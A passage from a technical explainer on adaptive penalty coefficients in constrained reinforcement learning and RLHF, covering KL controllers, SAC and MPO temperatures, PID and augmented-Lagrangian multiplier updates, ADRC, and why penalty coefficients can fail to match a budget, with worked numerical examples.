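A more serious difference is that the controller measures the KL of the current policy, not of the best policy for the current β. At the start of fine-tuning, the policy is identical to the reference, so the KL is zero whatever β is. The controller therefore cuts β by 2% per update even if β is already too low. If the KL stays more than 20% below the target for 100 updates, β falls to about 13% of its starting value. By the time the KL reaches the target, β may be far too low to hold it there, which is one way oscillation starts.

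The initial β thus matters more here than in PPO. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used an adaptive KL controller but still searched for a good initial coefficient between 0.2 and 0.4, and discarded runs that ended with a KL above 20 nats. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with an adaptive controller started at β = 0.05, and its reward began to drop partway through training. The paper attributes this to the policy moving so far from the original model that the KL term dominated the reward.

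In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues knew the true reward function and could estimate the tilted policy's reward from samples, so they could compare their trained policies with the best ones. After 2 million texts, their policies earned clearly less than the best policy with the same KL, but longer training closed most of the gap. The final β in a run of normal length is therefore not quite the shadow price of the KL target, even if the controller has hit the target exactly.

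PPO's rule departs furthest from dual ascent because it measures KL from the previous policy, so each update is a new problem with its own reference, dual function and matching β. It also puts the old policy first in the KL, the reverse of the order in the penalty for drift. Limiting each update does not limit the total drift. With at most 0.01 nats per update, an agent can go from 10% to over 90% success in 14 updates, ending about 1.8 nats from where it started. PPO's rule is therefore better understood as a way of controlling the size of each update, while Ziegler's controller is a rough form of dual ascent on one fixed problem.

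### Temperatures in MPO and soft actor-critic

In some robot control algorithms, the controller for the coefficient comes directly from the dual. The coefficient is called a *temperature* in these algorithms because a high value makes behaviour more random or keeps it closer to the reference.

Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation (MPO) uses the tilting formula to compute the slope of the dual without first training a policy to convergence. Abdolmaleki and colleagues estimate the slope by reweighting actions sampled from the current policy, and take up to 1,000 gradient steps on the temperature before replacing that policy.

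The reference is the current policy, as in PPO, so the KL budget of 0.1 nats limits each round of improvement rather than the total drift. The neural network must then learn to match the reweighted actions. Abdolmaleki and colleagues set two more KL limits on this step, one for the average action and a much tighter one for the spread of actions. This step has no closed-form solution, so they alternate between updating the network and updating the multipliers.

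The same limits worked on all 18 tasks of a standard suite. A variant with a hand-set entropy bonus performed well once its coefficient was tuned for each task. That variant also dropped the KL limits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of automatic tuning. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018) likewise sets a KL limit and solves for the temperature, on the grounds that tuning it by hand is difficult.

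Soft actor-critic, another common algorithm for robots, sets a minimum on the policy's entropy. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) treats the temperature α as the dual variable of this requirement. A fixed α is hard to choose because the resulting entropy varies unpredictably between tasks, and during training as the policy improves. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the quantity that the algorithm minimizes over α:

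average of −α·(log π(a|s) + H̄) = α·(H − H̄)

The slope is H − H̄, where H is the policy's entropy and H̄ is the target, so α rises when the entropy is below the target. Suppose a robot has four actions and a target of 1 nat. If it picks one action 70% of the time and the others 10% each, its entropy is 0.94 nats, so α rises slightly.

Soft actor-critic's entropy target is equivalent to a KL budget. With four actions, a policy's entropy equals ln 4 minus its KL divergence from the uniform policy, which picks all four equally often. A minimum entropy of 1 nat therefore allows a KL divergence of at most 0.386 nats. The uniform policy never changes, unlike the reference policies in PPO and MPO, so soft actor-critic is closer to dual ascent on a fixed problem.

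*Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives its temperature update by solving for the best policy at a fixed temperature and then adjusting the temperature. In practice, it replaces the exact solution with neural networks and stochastic gradient steps, so the inner maximization is still unfinished when the temperature changes. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) updates the logarithm of the temperature α, which keeps α positive. It also lowers the entropy target during training, which changes the temperature needed to meet it.

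### Multipliers for harm and overspending

Language-model training uses the same kind of update for ordinary costs. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, scores helpfulness with one model and harm with another, and maximizes helpfulness minus λ times harm. During training, λ rises when the average harm score of recent answers exceeds the limit and falls when it is below the limit. The method updates log λ, so λ stays positive here too.

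Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, learn several multipliers at once. Their agents complete tasks such as operating simulated apps, with a limited budget of steps, tool calls or tokens. The budget varies by task, and the agent reads in its instructions how much it has left. Training must keep overspending to at most 5% of runs *at each budget*.

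Training uses a separate multiplier for each of six budgets. A single shared multiplier would limit only the average overspend rate, so the agent could often exceed tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. A successful run earns a reward of 1, and a run that overspends has the multiplier for its budget subtracted from its reward. After each batch, each multiplier rises or falls in proportion to how far the measured overspend rate for its budget is above or below 5%.

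This is dual ascent with a cap on the coefficient. The coefficient starts at zero. It can't exceed 1, because otherwise a success that went over budget would score less than a failure that stayed within it. If the coefficient reaches the cap and the agent still exceeds the budget too often, the controller can't increase the penalty further, so Lamb and colleagues do not claim that training converges or meets the 5% limit.

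The settings also make the coefficient rise much faster than it falls. For the larger of the two models, each update changes the coefficient by 0.06 times the gap between the share of runs that exceed their budget and the 5% target. The coefficient therefore rises by 0.057 if every run exceeds its budget but falls by only 0.003 if none does. At that rate, a coefficient of 0.5 would need at least 167 updates to return to zero, and training lasts for only 120. The measured share is also noisy because a batch may contain only eight runs at a given budget, so a single run over budget puts it at 12.5%, more than double the target.

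A learned penalty coefficient can also have no effect. The training algorithm compares runs of the same task with the same budget and reinforces the better ones. If every run exceeds the budget, they all receive the same penalty, which cancels out of the comparison. This is most likely early in training on tight budgets, when the agent most needs correcting. Lamb and colleagues therefore tested a version that adds a second penalty, with a fixed coefficient, that grows with the amount over budget. They capped the learned coefficient at 0.5 to make room for it.

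They compared ten methods for training an agent to work within a budget, measuring how often it succeeded at each budget. On average, the learned coefficient alone fell 7.5 percentage points short of the best method at each budget. Adding the penalty cut the shortfall to 2.9 points, the smallest of the ten. A much simpler rule, which learns no coefficient and gives no reward to any run that exceeds the budget, fell 3.3 points short. Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run per method, so the 0.4-point difference between the last two is too small to show that learning the coefficient justifies the added complexity.

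## Why do adaptive coefficients oscillate, and what does PID control change?

Dual ascent raises the coefficient as long as the cost is over the budget, so the coefficient peaks just as the cost returns to the budget, and then pushes the cost below it. The coefficient then falls until the cost has climbed back to the budget, and by then it is too low to keep the cost from going over again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) plots a simulated robot's training run in which this cycle never stopped and the coefficient peaked about a quarter of a cycle after the cost did.

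### A weight on a spring

Suppose a single number x describes the policy, such as a robot's speed, and the expected cost is also x. Training moves x in the direction that raises the Lagrangian, while dual ascent moves λ:

ẋ = J′(x) − λ

λ̇ = α·(x − d)

A dot means the rate of change during training, J′ is the slope of the return, and α sets how fast the coefficient moves. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives an equation for the violation e = x − d:

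ë + a·ė + α·e = 0

Here a = −J″(x) is the curvature of the return, positive where the return bends downwards. A weight on a spring with friction obeys the same equation. The coefficient's rate α corresponds to the stiffness of the spring, and the curvature a corresponds to the friction that makes the swings die out.

Platt and Barr's *Constrained Differential Optimization* introduced this method in the 1980s for neural networks with many parameters. The friction is then a matrix, equal to the curvature of the objective plus λ times the curvature of the cost. They showed that if the friction is positive in every direction, the network settles at a point that meets the constraint, though it may oscillate on the way.

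How much the cost oscillates around the budget depends on the *damping ratio*, a/(2√α), and it oscillates only when this ratio is below 1. With a curvature of a = 0.2 and a multiplier rate of α = 1, the ratio is only 0.1. If the cost starts one unit over the budget and is initially not changing, it swings to 0.73 below the budget, then 0.53 above. The swings take about 30 units of time, or nearly five full cycles, to shrink to 0.05.

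Without curvature, the oscillations never shrink. This happens on the straight stretches of a CMDP's frontier, where return rises in proportion to cost. A KL penalty or an entropy bonus adds curvature, which damps the oscillations. If return curves upwards as cost rises, the damping is negative and the oscillations grow.

### Adding friction

Engineers have long dealt with this kind of oscillation in thermostats and cruise controls. Their standard tool, PID control, responds to the present error (P), the accumulated error (I) and the error's rate of change (D). Dual ascent uses only the accumulated error, and Stooke and colleagues added the other two terms.

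The proportional term adds K_P times the current violation to the coefficient. In the spring equation, this becomes extra friction:

ë + (a + K_P)·ė + α·e = 0

With K_P = 1.8, the total friction in the example is 2 and the damping ratio is 1. From the same starting point, the cost now approaches the budget without crossing it and comes within 0.05 after about 5 units of time instead of 30. Too much friction also slows convergence. With K_P = 20, the cost takes about 60 units of time to get that close.

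### The algorithm, line by line

After each batch of experience, the algorithm of Stooke and colleagues measures the average cost C and updates the coefficient in five steps:

1. **Violation:** Δ ← C − d
2. **Rise:** ∂ ← max(0, C − C_prev)
3. **Accumulated violation:** I ← max(0, I + Δ)
4. **Coefficient:** λ ← max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)
5. **Memory:** C_prev ← C

If K_P and K_D are zero, λ is K_I·I, and line 3 is the dual ascent update with step size K_I. The proportional and derivative terms are added for control and don't come from the dual function.

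The table shows four batches with a budget of 25, K_P = 0.05, K_I = 0.02 and K_D = 0.05. The costs are invented, and the cost before the first batch was 25.

| Cost | Proportional part | Integral part (dual ascent) | Derivative part | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 24 | −0.05 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.53 |

In the third batch the cost is falling, but dual ascent alone would still raise the coefficient from 0.50 to 0.60. The full PID controller cuts it from 1.50 to 0.85.

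The integral term is necessary because the other two vanish once the cost settles at the budget. If the budget restricts the agent, keeping the cost there requires a positive coefficient, which only the accumulated sum can supply. Suppose the matching coefficient in the spring example is 1 and the controller has only a proportional term, with a gain of 1.8. The cost then settles 0.5 above the budget, because the coefficient would fall to zero without a violation. With the integral term, the sum grows until K_I·I equals the matching coefficient. The proportional and derivative terms therefore change the path of the coefficient but not the value it should settle at.

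The derivative term acts before the cost reaches the budget. In the spring equation it adds weight rather than friction:

(1 + K_D)·ë + (a + K_P)·ė + α·e = 0

If the cost is rising towards the budget, the coefficient starts at zero and there is little damping, a derivative gain of K_D = 3 makes the cost approach at a quarter of the speed and overshoot by half as much as it would with K_D = 0. But a larger K_D also makes the oscillations take longer to die out. Stooke and colleagues warn that derivative control may be prone to instability. Their derivative term responds only to increases in cost, so it never slows a decrease.

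### Keeping the policy's steps the same size

A large λ creates a separate problem. The policy's update follows the gradient of the return minus λ times the gradient of the cost, so a tenfold rise in λ can make the update almost ten times larger and destabilize learning. Stooke and colleagues divide the whole update by 1 + λ:

[∇J − λ·∇C] / (1 + λ)

When λ = 9, dividing by 1 + λ changes the gradients' weights from 1 and 9 to 0.1 and 0.9. Because the divisor is positive, this doesn't change which policy is best for a given λ. *CSPO* (2026) describes the rescaling as preserving the gradient's direction while normalizing its size. It also points out that the controller's extra terms add settings to tune.

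Stooke and colleagues also have the agent predict future reward and future cost separately. If it made a single prediction of reward minus λ times cost, it would have to relearn that prediction every time λ changed.

### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested their method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. They combined it with PPO and used four tasks:

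| Task | Robot | Cost limit per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | A simple point-like robot | 25 |
| CarButton1 | A car | 50 |
| DoggoGoal2 | A four-legged robot with 12 joints | 50 |
| DoggoButton1 | The same four-legged robot | 200 |

They varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, set K_P to 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs per setting. They scored safety by summing the violations over all of training, so a run that ended within the limit could still score badly.

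The cost oscillated or overshot in most of the environments without the proportional term. Adding the term reduced total violations in all four tasks whenever K_I was below 0.1. On DoggoGoal2, it reduced most oscillations to the noise level for any K_I above 0.0001. Some of these settings achieved a combination of high returns and few violations that no setting of plain dual ascent matched.

Raising K_I also removed the oscillations in cost, but it lowered the return, probably because the coefficient itself still swung widely. In the spring equation, a coefficient that starts at zero with little friction swings between zero and twice its matching value, however fast it moves. Making it faster makes the swings in cost smaller and more frequent but doesn't shrink the coefficient's own swings. On DoggoButton1 with K_I = 0.1, the coefficient kept jumping between extremes, so the agent often had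 little chance to learn from its rewards. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the coefficient was fairly steady and the return stayed high.

On DoggoButton1, the derivative term prevented the overshoot that remained under both simpler controllers. In two other tests, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. The derivative term made the cost climb more gradually to the new limit and overshoot it less.

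Suitable gains for the controller depend on the scale of the reward, as the matching coefficient does. On PointGoal1, Stooke and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 while keeping K_I at 0.001 and K_P at 0.1. With rewards ten times larger, training went as if every gain were ten times smaller, and the coefficient had still not settled when the run ended. They fixed this by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length. The learning curves then almost coincided across the hundredfold range of rewards. With this fix, λ is no longer the marginal return per unit of budget, but multiplying it by the same ratio recovers that value.

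### A comparison that found no difference

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) used PID control as a baseline for their method, which shows the agent how much of its budget is left. They compared PID control with plain dual ascent, combining both with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that limits the KL divergence of each update. Even after a lot of tuning, they saw no significant difference in performance, though they said PID control made training somewhat more stable.

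In the robot-arm task, the cost limit was 10. The average cost was 6.4 with plain dual ascent and 5.7 with PID, and the task scores were almost identical. PID did better in the worst episodes, with a 99th percentile cost of 10.9, compared with 14.9 for dual ascent. However, none of the Lagrangian methods converged on this task.

In a second task, a point robot had to reach a goal under a cost limit of 20. The two ways of finding the coefficient gave average costs of 19.2 and 18.2, but TRPO with no limit averaged 16.2. The limit apparently didn't bind, so this task was a poor test for comparing them.

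Both papers used data from training, but Stooke and colleagues added up the violations, while Sootla and colleagues reported averages and high percentiles of cost. An average can hide oscillation, because costs below the limit offset costs above it. The theory also predicts similar end performance, since two controllers that settle should settle at the same coefficient. PID is more useful for training a real robot, which can break things while it learns, than for training in a simulator and keeping only the final policy.

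Real training also departs from the spring equation. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies environments that change periodically, which can drive the coefficient's oscillation much as well-timed pushes drive a swing. With PID control, training locked into such an oscillation in only 2 of 50 runs. At one frequency, the theory predicted locking in at least 6 of 10 runs, but none locked. The paper attributes the failed prediction to the fact that λ cannot fall below zero, which the linear theory leaves out. With plain dual ascent, λ was at zero for a quarter of the time. Locking lowered the return but left the constraint satisfied, and PID recovered between a fifth and a quarter of the lost return.

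### Why momentum makes it worse

*Momentum*, the most common way to speed up gradient descent, keeps part of the previous step in each new one. Dual ascent is a form of gradient descent, so momentum can be added to it, but *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) shows that this makes the oscillation worse.

They study a controller with only proportional and integral terms, called PI control. Leaving out the floor at zero, it changes the coefficient after each measurement by

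K_I·e_t + K_P·(e_t − e_{t−1})

With K_I = 0.1, K_P = 0.3 and a previous violation of 10, the coefficient goes up by 1.8 if the violation rises to 12, compared with 1.2 under dual ascent. If the violation falls to 8, the coefficient goes up by 0.2 instead of 0.8. If it falls to 6, the coefficient goes down by 0.6 even though the cost is still over the budget, while dual ascent would raise it by 0.6.

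Sohrabi and colleagues prove that ordinary positive momentum is equivalent to a PI controller with a negative K_P and a smoothed error. Momentum therefore raises the coefficient more when the cost is improving and less when it is worsening. In the spring equation, a negative K_P removes friction.

Their experiments trained classifiers rather than agents. Of the methods tested on a small problem with known multipliers, only PI control converged to them. In another experiment, they limited each layer of an image-recognition network to 30% of its full density. Plain dual ascent left the layers between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, which wasted capacity. PI control kept every layer within 2 points of the limit and raised test accuracy from 84.1% to 86.2%.

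The proportional term also amplifies noise in the cost measurements. In a fairness task, PI control was unstable until Sohrabi and colleagues smoothed the error heavily. Stooke and colleagues had also smoothed their proportional and derivative terms. Smoothing delays the controller's response, so noise in the cost limits how much damping the controller can add.

### PI control as an augmented Lagrangian

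Optimization researchers had another remedy for oscillation long before PID Lagrangian methods. The *augmented Lagrangian*, from 1969, adds a quadratic penalty on the violation. For a cost that must equal d exactly, it is

J(π) − λ·(C(π) − d) − (c/2)·(C(π) − d)²

and its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is

∇J − [λ + c·(C − d)]·∇C

The expression in square brackets is the coefficient a PI controller would use. Its integral part is λ, which dual ascent accumulates, and its proportional part is c times the current violation, so K_P = c.

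Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove a precise version of this observation in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*. If the cost must equal d and the two methods start from matching values, they produce the same sequence of parameters. With an upper limit, the sequences can differ because the methods apply the floor at zero at different points. They still have the same stable solutions, provided every limit that the solution meets with equality has a positive multiplier.

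The theorem also implies that PID control has the same curvature term in its friction as the quadratic penalty. PID's friction includes λ times the curvature of the cost, and its λ includes the proportional part. Stooke and colleagues had argued that the quadratic penalty adds this unwanted term and that PID avoids it.

The equivalence matters most when the return curves upward near the budget. Suppose the return there is x + 0.1·(x − d)², with cost x as before. The matching coefficient is 1, and subtracting 1·(x − d) from the return leaves 0.1·(x − d)² plus a constant. This is lowest at the budget, so an agent that maximizes it moves away from the right policy. A quadratic penalty with c = 0.5 subtracts another 0.25·(x − d)², which turns the minimum into a maximum, so the agent moves towards the budget. The term that damps the oscillations therefore also makes the solution stable.

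Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove more generally that, under standard regularity conditions, PI control with a large enough proportional term and small enough steps can converge to any strict local solution of the constrained problem. This includes solutions that plain dual ascent can't reach. Ramirez and colleagues confirmed this on a small non-convex problem that no fixed coefficient solves. The guarantee is local, so training must start close enough to a solution, and that solution may not be the best one overall. Nobody knows in advance how large the proportional term must be, and one that is too large slows convergence, as K_P = 20 did in the spring example.

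The equivalence also requires exactly one gradient step on the policy between changes to the coefficient. From the second step onwards, a PI controller holds the coefficient fixed, so the policy updates follow the gradient of the ordinary Lagrangian, whereas the quadratic penalty would continue to adjust to the current cost. Stooke and colleagues took eight policy steps per change, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover their experiments. For such cases, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian itself.

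### Estimating the disturbance

*Active disturbance rejection control* (ADRC) also comes from engineering. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats everything that makes the cost hard to predict, including noise and the agent's own learning, as one unknown disturbance. A formula called an observer estimates this disturbance from recent costs, and the controller adjusts λ to cancel it.

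The controller also tracks a moving target, which starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. If the cost stays at 60, the limit is 25, and the target approaches the limit at a rate of 0.1 per update, the target is about 51 after 10 updates and about 26 after 50. This gradual change keeps an early violation from building up a huge coefficient that later causes an overshoot.

Substituting the observer's formula into ADRC's update gives a proportional, an integral and a derivative term, all applied to the gap between the cost and the target. With a fixed target and a fixed observer setting, ADRC is therefore a PID controller. The paper presents PID as a special case of ADRC, which understates how close the two are. ADRC adds a moving target and a rule that sets the observer, and therefore the three gains, from the cost's past behaviour.

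Zhang and colleagues compared the controllers on two simulated driving tasks, CarPush and RacecarGoal, with four learning algorithms. These are the shares of training during which the agent was over the limit:

| Algorithm and task | Dual ascent | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
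| DDPG, CarPush | 66% | 52% | 47% |
| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3, CarPush | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

PID beat dual ascent in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a modest margin, and ADRC had the lowest figure in all eight. In the best cases, which the paper highlights, ADRC cuts the violation rate by 74%, the size of violations by 89% and the average cost by 67%. In the table, ADRC's violation rate is between 3% and 42% lower than PID's. The results vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of around 20 percentage points for PPO on RacecarGoal. Even with ADRC, every agent spent more than a quarter of its training over the limit.

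Much of the improvement over PID appears to come from the moving target. In a separate test with PPO on RacecarGoal, the violation rate was 33% with the full method, 65% without the moving target and 79% with PID. ADRC also needs tuning. Changing one of its gains from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%, although Zhang and colleagues describe the method as robust because even 70% was better than PID.

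ADRC's advantage over PID can persist after training. In Swimmer, a simulated swimming task, the final TRPO policies were over the limit 12% of the time with ADRC and 38% with PID, and the ADRC policy also had a higher return. With PPO, the rates were 14% for ADRC and 28% for PID, at nearly the same return.

### Augmented Lagrangians in 2026

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds the quadratic penalty directly. The goal is to keep a car safe in every situation and not just on average, so a neural network gives each state its own coefficient. Oscillation is worse here, because raising the coefficient in a dangerous state can also raise it in safe states nearby. Zhang, Yang and colleagues train the network to match the value that the augmented Lagrangian's update prescribes for each state, and they report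 better safety and higher returns than existing methods. They chose this over PID partly because they judge that PID often fails to beat plain dual ascent in practice.

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the quadratic penalty to diffusion policies, which start with a random action and gradually remove its noise. The Lagrangian guides each step of this process, so a bumpy Lagrangian makes the actions erratic. The penalty smooths the Lagrangian near the limit, and the paper's agents earned competitive returns with fewer violations than earlier methods.

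They also state that the penalty leaves the best policy's action probabilities unchanged, but their formula doesn't support this in general. It applies the penalty to the expected cost of each *action*, so at the matching coefficient it changes the score of almost any action whose expected cost differs from the limit. In the original factory example, the limit is 7 tonnes and the best policy tosses a coin to choose between plans that emit 4 and 10 tonnes. A quadratic penalty on average emissions is zero for this policy, while a penalty on each plan's own emissions is positive every day.

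## Why does the match fail in deep reinforcement learning?

Damping can make λ settle, but a steady coefficient is useful only if it matches the budget. The step from budget to coefficient requires a coefficient that makes the best policy within the budget also the best under the penalty. The step from coefficient to cost requires that training with that coefficient produce a policy whose cost equals the budget. If the agent could use any randomized policy and learned perfectly, a matching coefficient would exist whenever Slater's condition held, and the cost could differ from the budget only if several policies tied for best under the penalty. But a neural network can represent only some policies, and training rarely finds the best of those.

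### A frontier that curves the wrong way

Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimizing cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit d. As x rises, cos x falls from 1 to 0 and sin x rises from 0 to 1, so the solution is the largest x that the limit allows. For d = 0.6, that is x ≈ 0.64, where cos x = 0.8.

Now replace the limit with a charge and minimize cos x + λ·sin x. The table shows this penalized loss at the right answer and at both ends of the range, with the lowest value in bold:

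| λ | x = 0 (cost 0) | x ≈ 0.64 (cost 0.6) | x = π/2 (cost 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | **0.5** |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | **0.75** |
| 1 | **1** | 1.4 | **1** |
| 1.5 | **1** | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The penalized loss is concave over the whole range, so its minimum is always at one end. Any coefficient below 1 gives x = π/2, where the cost exceeds the limit, and any coefficient above 1 gives x = 0, where the cost is zero even though 0.6 is allowed.

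The true multiplier for this limit is d/√(1 − d²) = 0.75. It is the shadow price, the rate at which cos x falls as the limit loosens. Yet using it as a fixed penalty coefficient still gives x = π/2, and the correct solution has the highest penalized loss in the range.

With this kind of curve, we can't convert the budget into a coefficient, because no coefficient makes the right answer optimal. Every λ except 1 still determines a cost. In line with Everett's theorem, x = π/2 is the best choice for a budget of 1, and x = 0 is the best for a budget of 0.

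Adjusting λ during training can still reach the answer. Ramirez and colleagues started at x = 0.5 and λ = 0 and used a PI controller, which adds a damping term K_P to dual ascent; they set K_P to 12. After 1,000 steps, x had reached the right value and λ had reached the true multiplier at every limit they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8. Without damping, x either oscillated around the answer or got stuck at an end of the range. A stability calculation for small steps shows that K_P must exceed (1 − d²)^(−3/2), where d is the limit. This threshold is about 2 for a limit of 0.6 and about 12 for a limit of 0.9.

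The example is adapted from Degrave and Korshunova's blog post *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (2021). It argues that many machine-learning problems have several objectives, and that combining them in a weighted sum makes the algorithms hard to tune.

Randomizing would also solve the problem if the limit applied to the average. Choosing x = π/2 with probability 0.6 and x = 0 otherwise gives an average cost of 0.6 and an average cos x of 0.4, half the value at the best fixed x. Reinforcement-learning agents can usually randomize, but they can still face a frontier like this one when the network can't represent the right mixture.

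### Policies that the network can't represent

The corridor robot from earlier earns 1 if it turns right at both doors. Suppose turning right at the first door costs 1 and the budget is 0.5. A robot that can tell the doors apart turns right at the first with probability 1/2 and always turns right at the second, so it earns 1/2 on average.

If its network treats the two doors as identical, the robot must turn right with the same probability p at both. Its cost is p and its return is p², so its best return within the budget of 1/2 is 1/4, at p = 1/2. The frontier for a budget d is now d², which curves upwards. Maximizing p² − λp gives p = 1 when λ is below 1, p = 0 when λ is above 1, and a tie between the two when λ is 1, so no coefficient gives p = 1/2.

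Paternain and colleagues tested the same kind of limitation in their grid with two bridges. The agent earned 10 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step it spent elsewhere. They divided the squares into groups and made the agent follow the same rule in every square of a group. Larger groups widened the duality gap, and with very large groups the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

They also proved a bound on the damage. Let ν measure how coarse the network is: for any policy, the network can represent one whose action probabilities differ from it by a total of at most ν in every state. If the target policy goes left 90% of the time and the closest available one does so 88% of the time, the total difference is 0.04, counting both actions. For one cost, the lowest value of the network's dual function is never above R*(d), the best return of any policy within the budget, and falls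 below it by at most

(B₀ + λ_ν·B)·ν/(1 − γ)²

Here B₀ and B are the largest reward and cost in a single step, γ is the discount factor, and λ_ν is the matching coefficient for a slightly tighter budget. If no policy meets the tighter budget, λ_ν is infinite and the bound is useless.

The published bound divides by 1 − γ instead of its square. The proof correctly shows that the two policies' occupancy measures differ by at most ν/(1 − γ), but then omits the factor of 1/(1 − γ) that converts these shares of time into discounted totals. For example, if an agent earns 1 per step until it slips and nothing afterwards, its return with γ = 0.99 and no slips is 100. If the network can't push the probability of slipping below 0.1% per step, ν is 0.002 and the best return is about 91, a loss of about 9. The published formula allows a loss of only 0.2, while the corrected one allows 20.

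Even the corrected bound limits only the value of the dual function. In the corridor, the minimum of the coarse network's dual function is 1/2, which is also the best return of a robot that can tell the doors apart. But the coarse network's best policy within the budget has a return of 1/4.

The bound also doesn't limit the cost at a given coefficient. Suppose a factory can either stay shut or run round the clock, which earns a profit of 10 and emits 10 tonnes. At λ = 1 the two plans tie. If an imperfect policy network earns 9.99 instead of 10 when the factory runs, the dual function changes by at most 0.01, but at λ = 1 the factory now stays shut and emits nothing. At λ = 0.998 it runs and emits 10 tonnes. Both steps can therefore fail when the policy class is limited.

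Paternain and colleagues add that many policy networks are less flexible than the theorem assumes, because they output only the average action and sometimes its spread. A robot controlled by such a network can't steer hard left half the time and hard right the other half, because its most likely action would be the average of the two, which is to go straight. This especially affects constrained problems, where the best policy may have to randomize. A language model is much less restricted because it gives each token its own probability.

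### Training that ends in the wrong place

Even if the coefficient is right and the network can represent the best policy, training may stop at a different policy, so the coefficient does not guarantee the corresponding cost.

In the cosine example with λ = 0.75, gradient descent ends at x = 0 if it starts below x = 0.64 and at x = π/2 if it starts above. The result can also depend on the coefficient's past values, even when its final value is the same. If training starts at x = 1 and λ stays at 0.75, x rises to π/2 and the cost is 1. If training starts at x = 1 but λ is 2 until x falls below 0.64 and then drops to 0.75, x falls to 0 and so does the cost.

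At x = π/2, raising λ has no effect on gradient descent because sin x is flat there, so the penalty adds nothing to the gradient even though a smaller x would have a lower cost. A policy can get stuck in a similar way, because an agent that almost never tries the safe route collects almost no experience showing that the route has a lower cost.

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same coefficient ended differently when only the random seed changed. The training schedule matters too. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems at four values of β. They used a version of the KL penalty that adds noise but on average doesn't pull the model in any direction. With one update per batch of answers, some runs were stable and reached the same accuracy as runs without a penalty. With four updates per batch,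 accuracy collapsed at every β. They plotted accuracy rather than KL, but the result shows that a setting absent from the Lagrangian can have a large effect.

With adaptive coefficients, training may also end before λ reaches the matching value. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small classifier whose average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. The matching multiplier was 1.83, and each run lasted 10,000 steps. Without a penalty the average probability was about 50%, or 0.2 below the target, so a dual step size of 0.0001 raised λ by only about 0.00002 per step. At the end λ was 0.20 and the probability was still 50%. A step size of 0.001 brought λ to 1.63 and the probability to 60%. The runs with the 15 largest of the 20 step sizes all reached the target.

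The classifier shows the effect of speed and duration, but it isn't a reinforcement-learning agent. The direct test of whether the coefficient's past values matter would be to bring several agents to the same final coefficient through different earlier values and compare their costs. Paternain, Ramirez, Shah and their colleagues did not run this test, so the cosine example shows only that such an effect is possible.

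### A KL penalty with the wrong gradient

Sometimes the training code penalizes a different quantity from the one the designer means to limit. KL divergence is the best-documented case. A language model has far too many possible answers to average over, so the code estimates the KL from a sample. Three estimates are common, and each gives a number for every sampled answer:

- **K1:** the log-ratio ln(π/π₀)
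- **K2:** half the square of the log-ratio
- **K3:** π₀/π − 1 + ln(π/π₀)

For the policy that answers "yes" 90% of the time while the reference does so 50% of the time, K1 is 0.59 for "yes" and −1.61 for "no", and K3 is 0.14 for "yes" and 2.39 for "no". Both average to the true KL of 0.37 nats. K3 is popular because it is never negative and varies much less than K1 when the two policies are close. If the policy instead answers "yes" 55% of the time, K3's standard deviation is less than a hundredth of K1's.

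The code can subtract β times the KL estimate from each answer's reward, or it can add that term to the training loss and differentiate it. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that the second method usually gives the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the log-ratio of each answer and how often the policy gives that answer. Differentiating the estimate captures only the change in the log-ratio, because the software treats the sampled answers as fixed.

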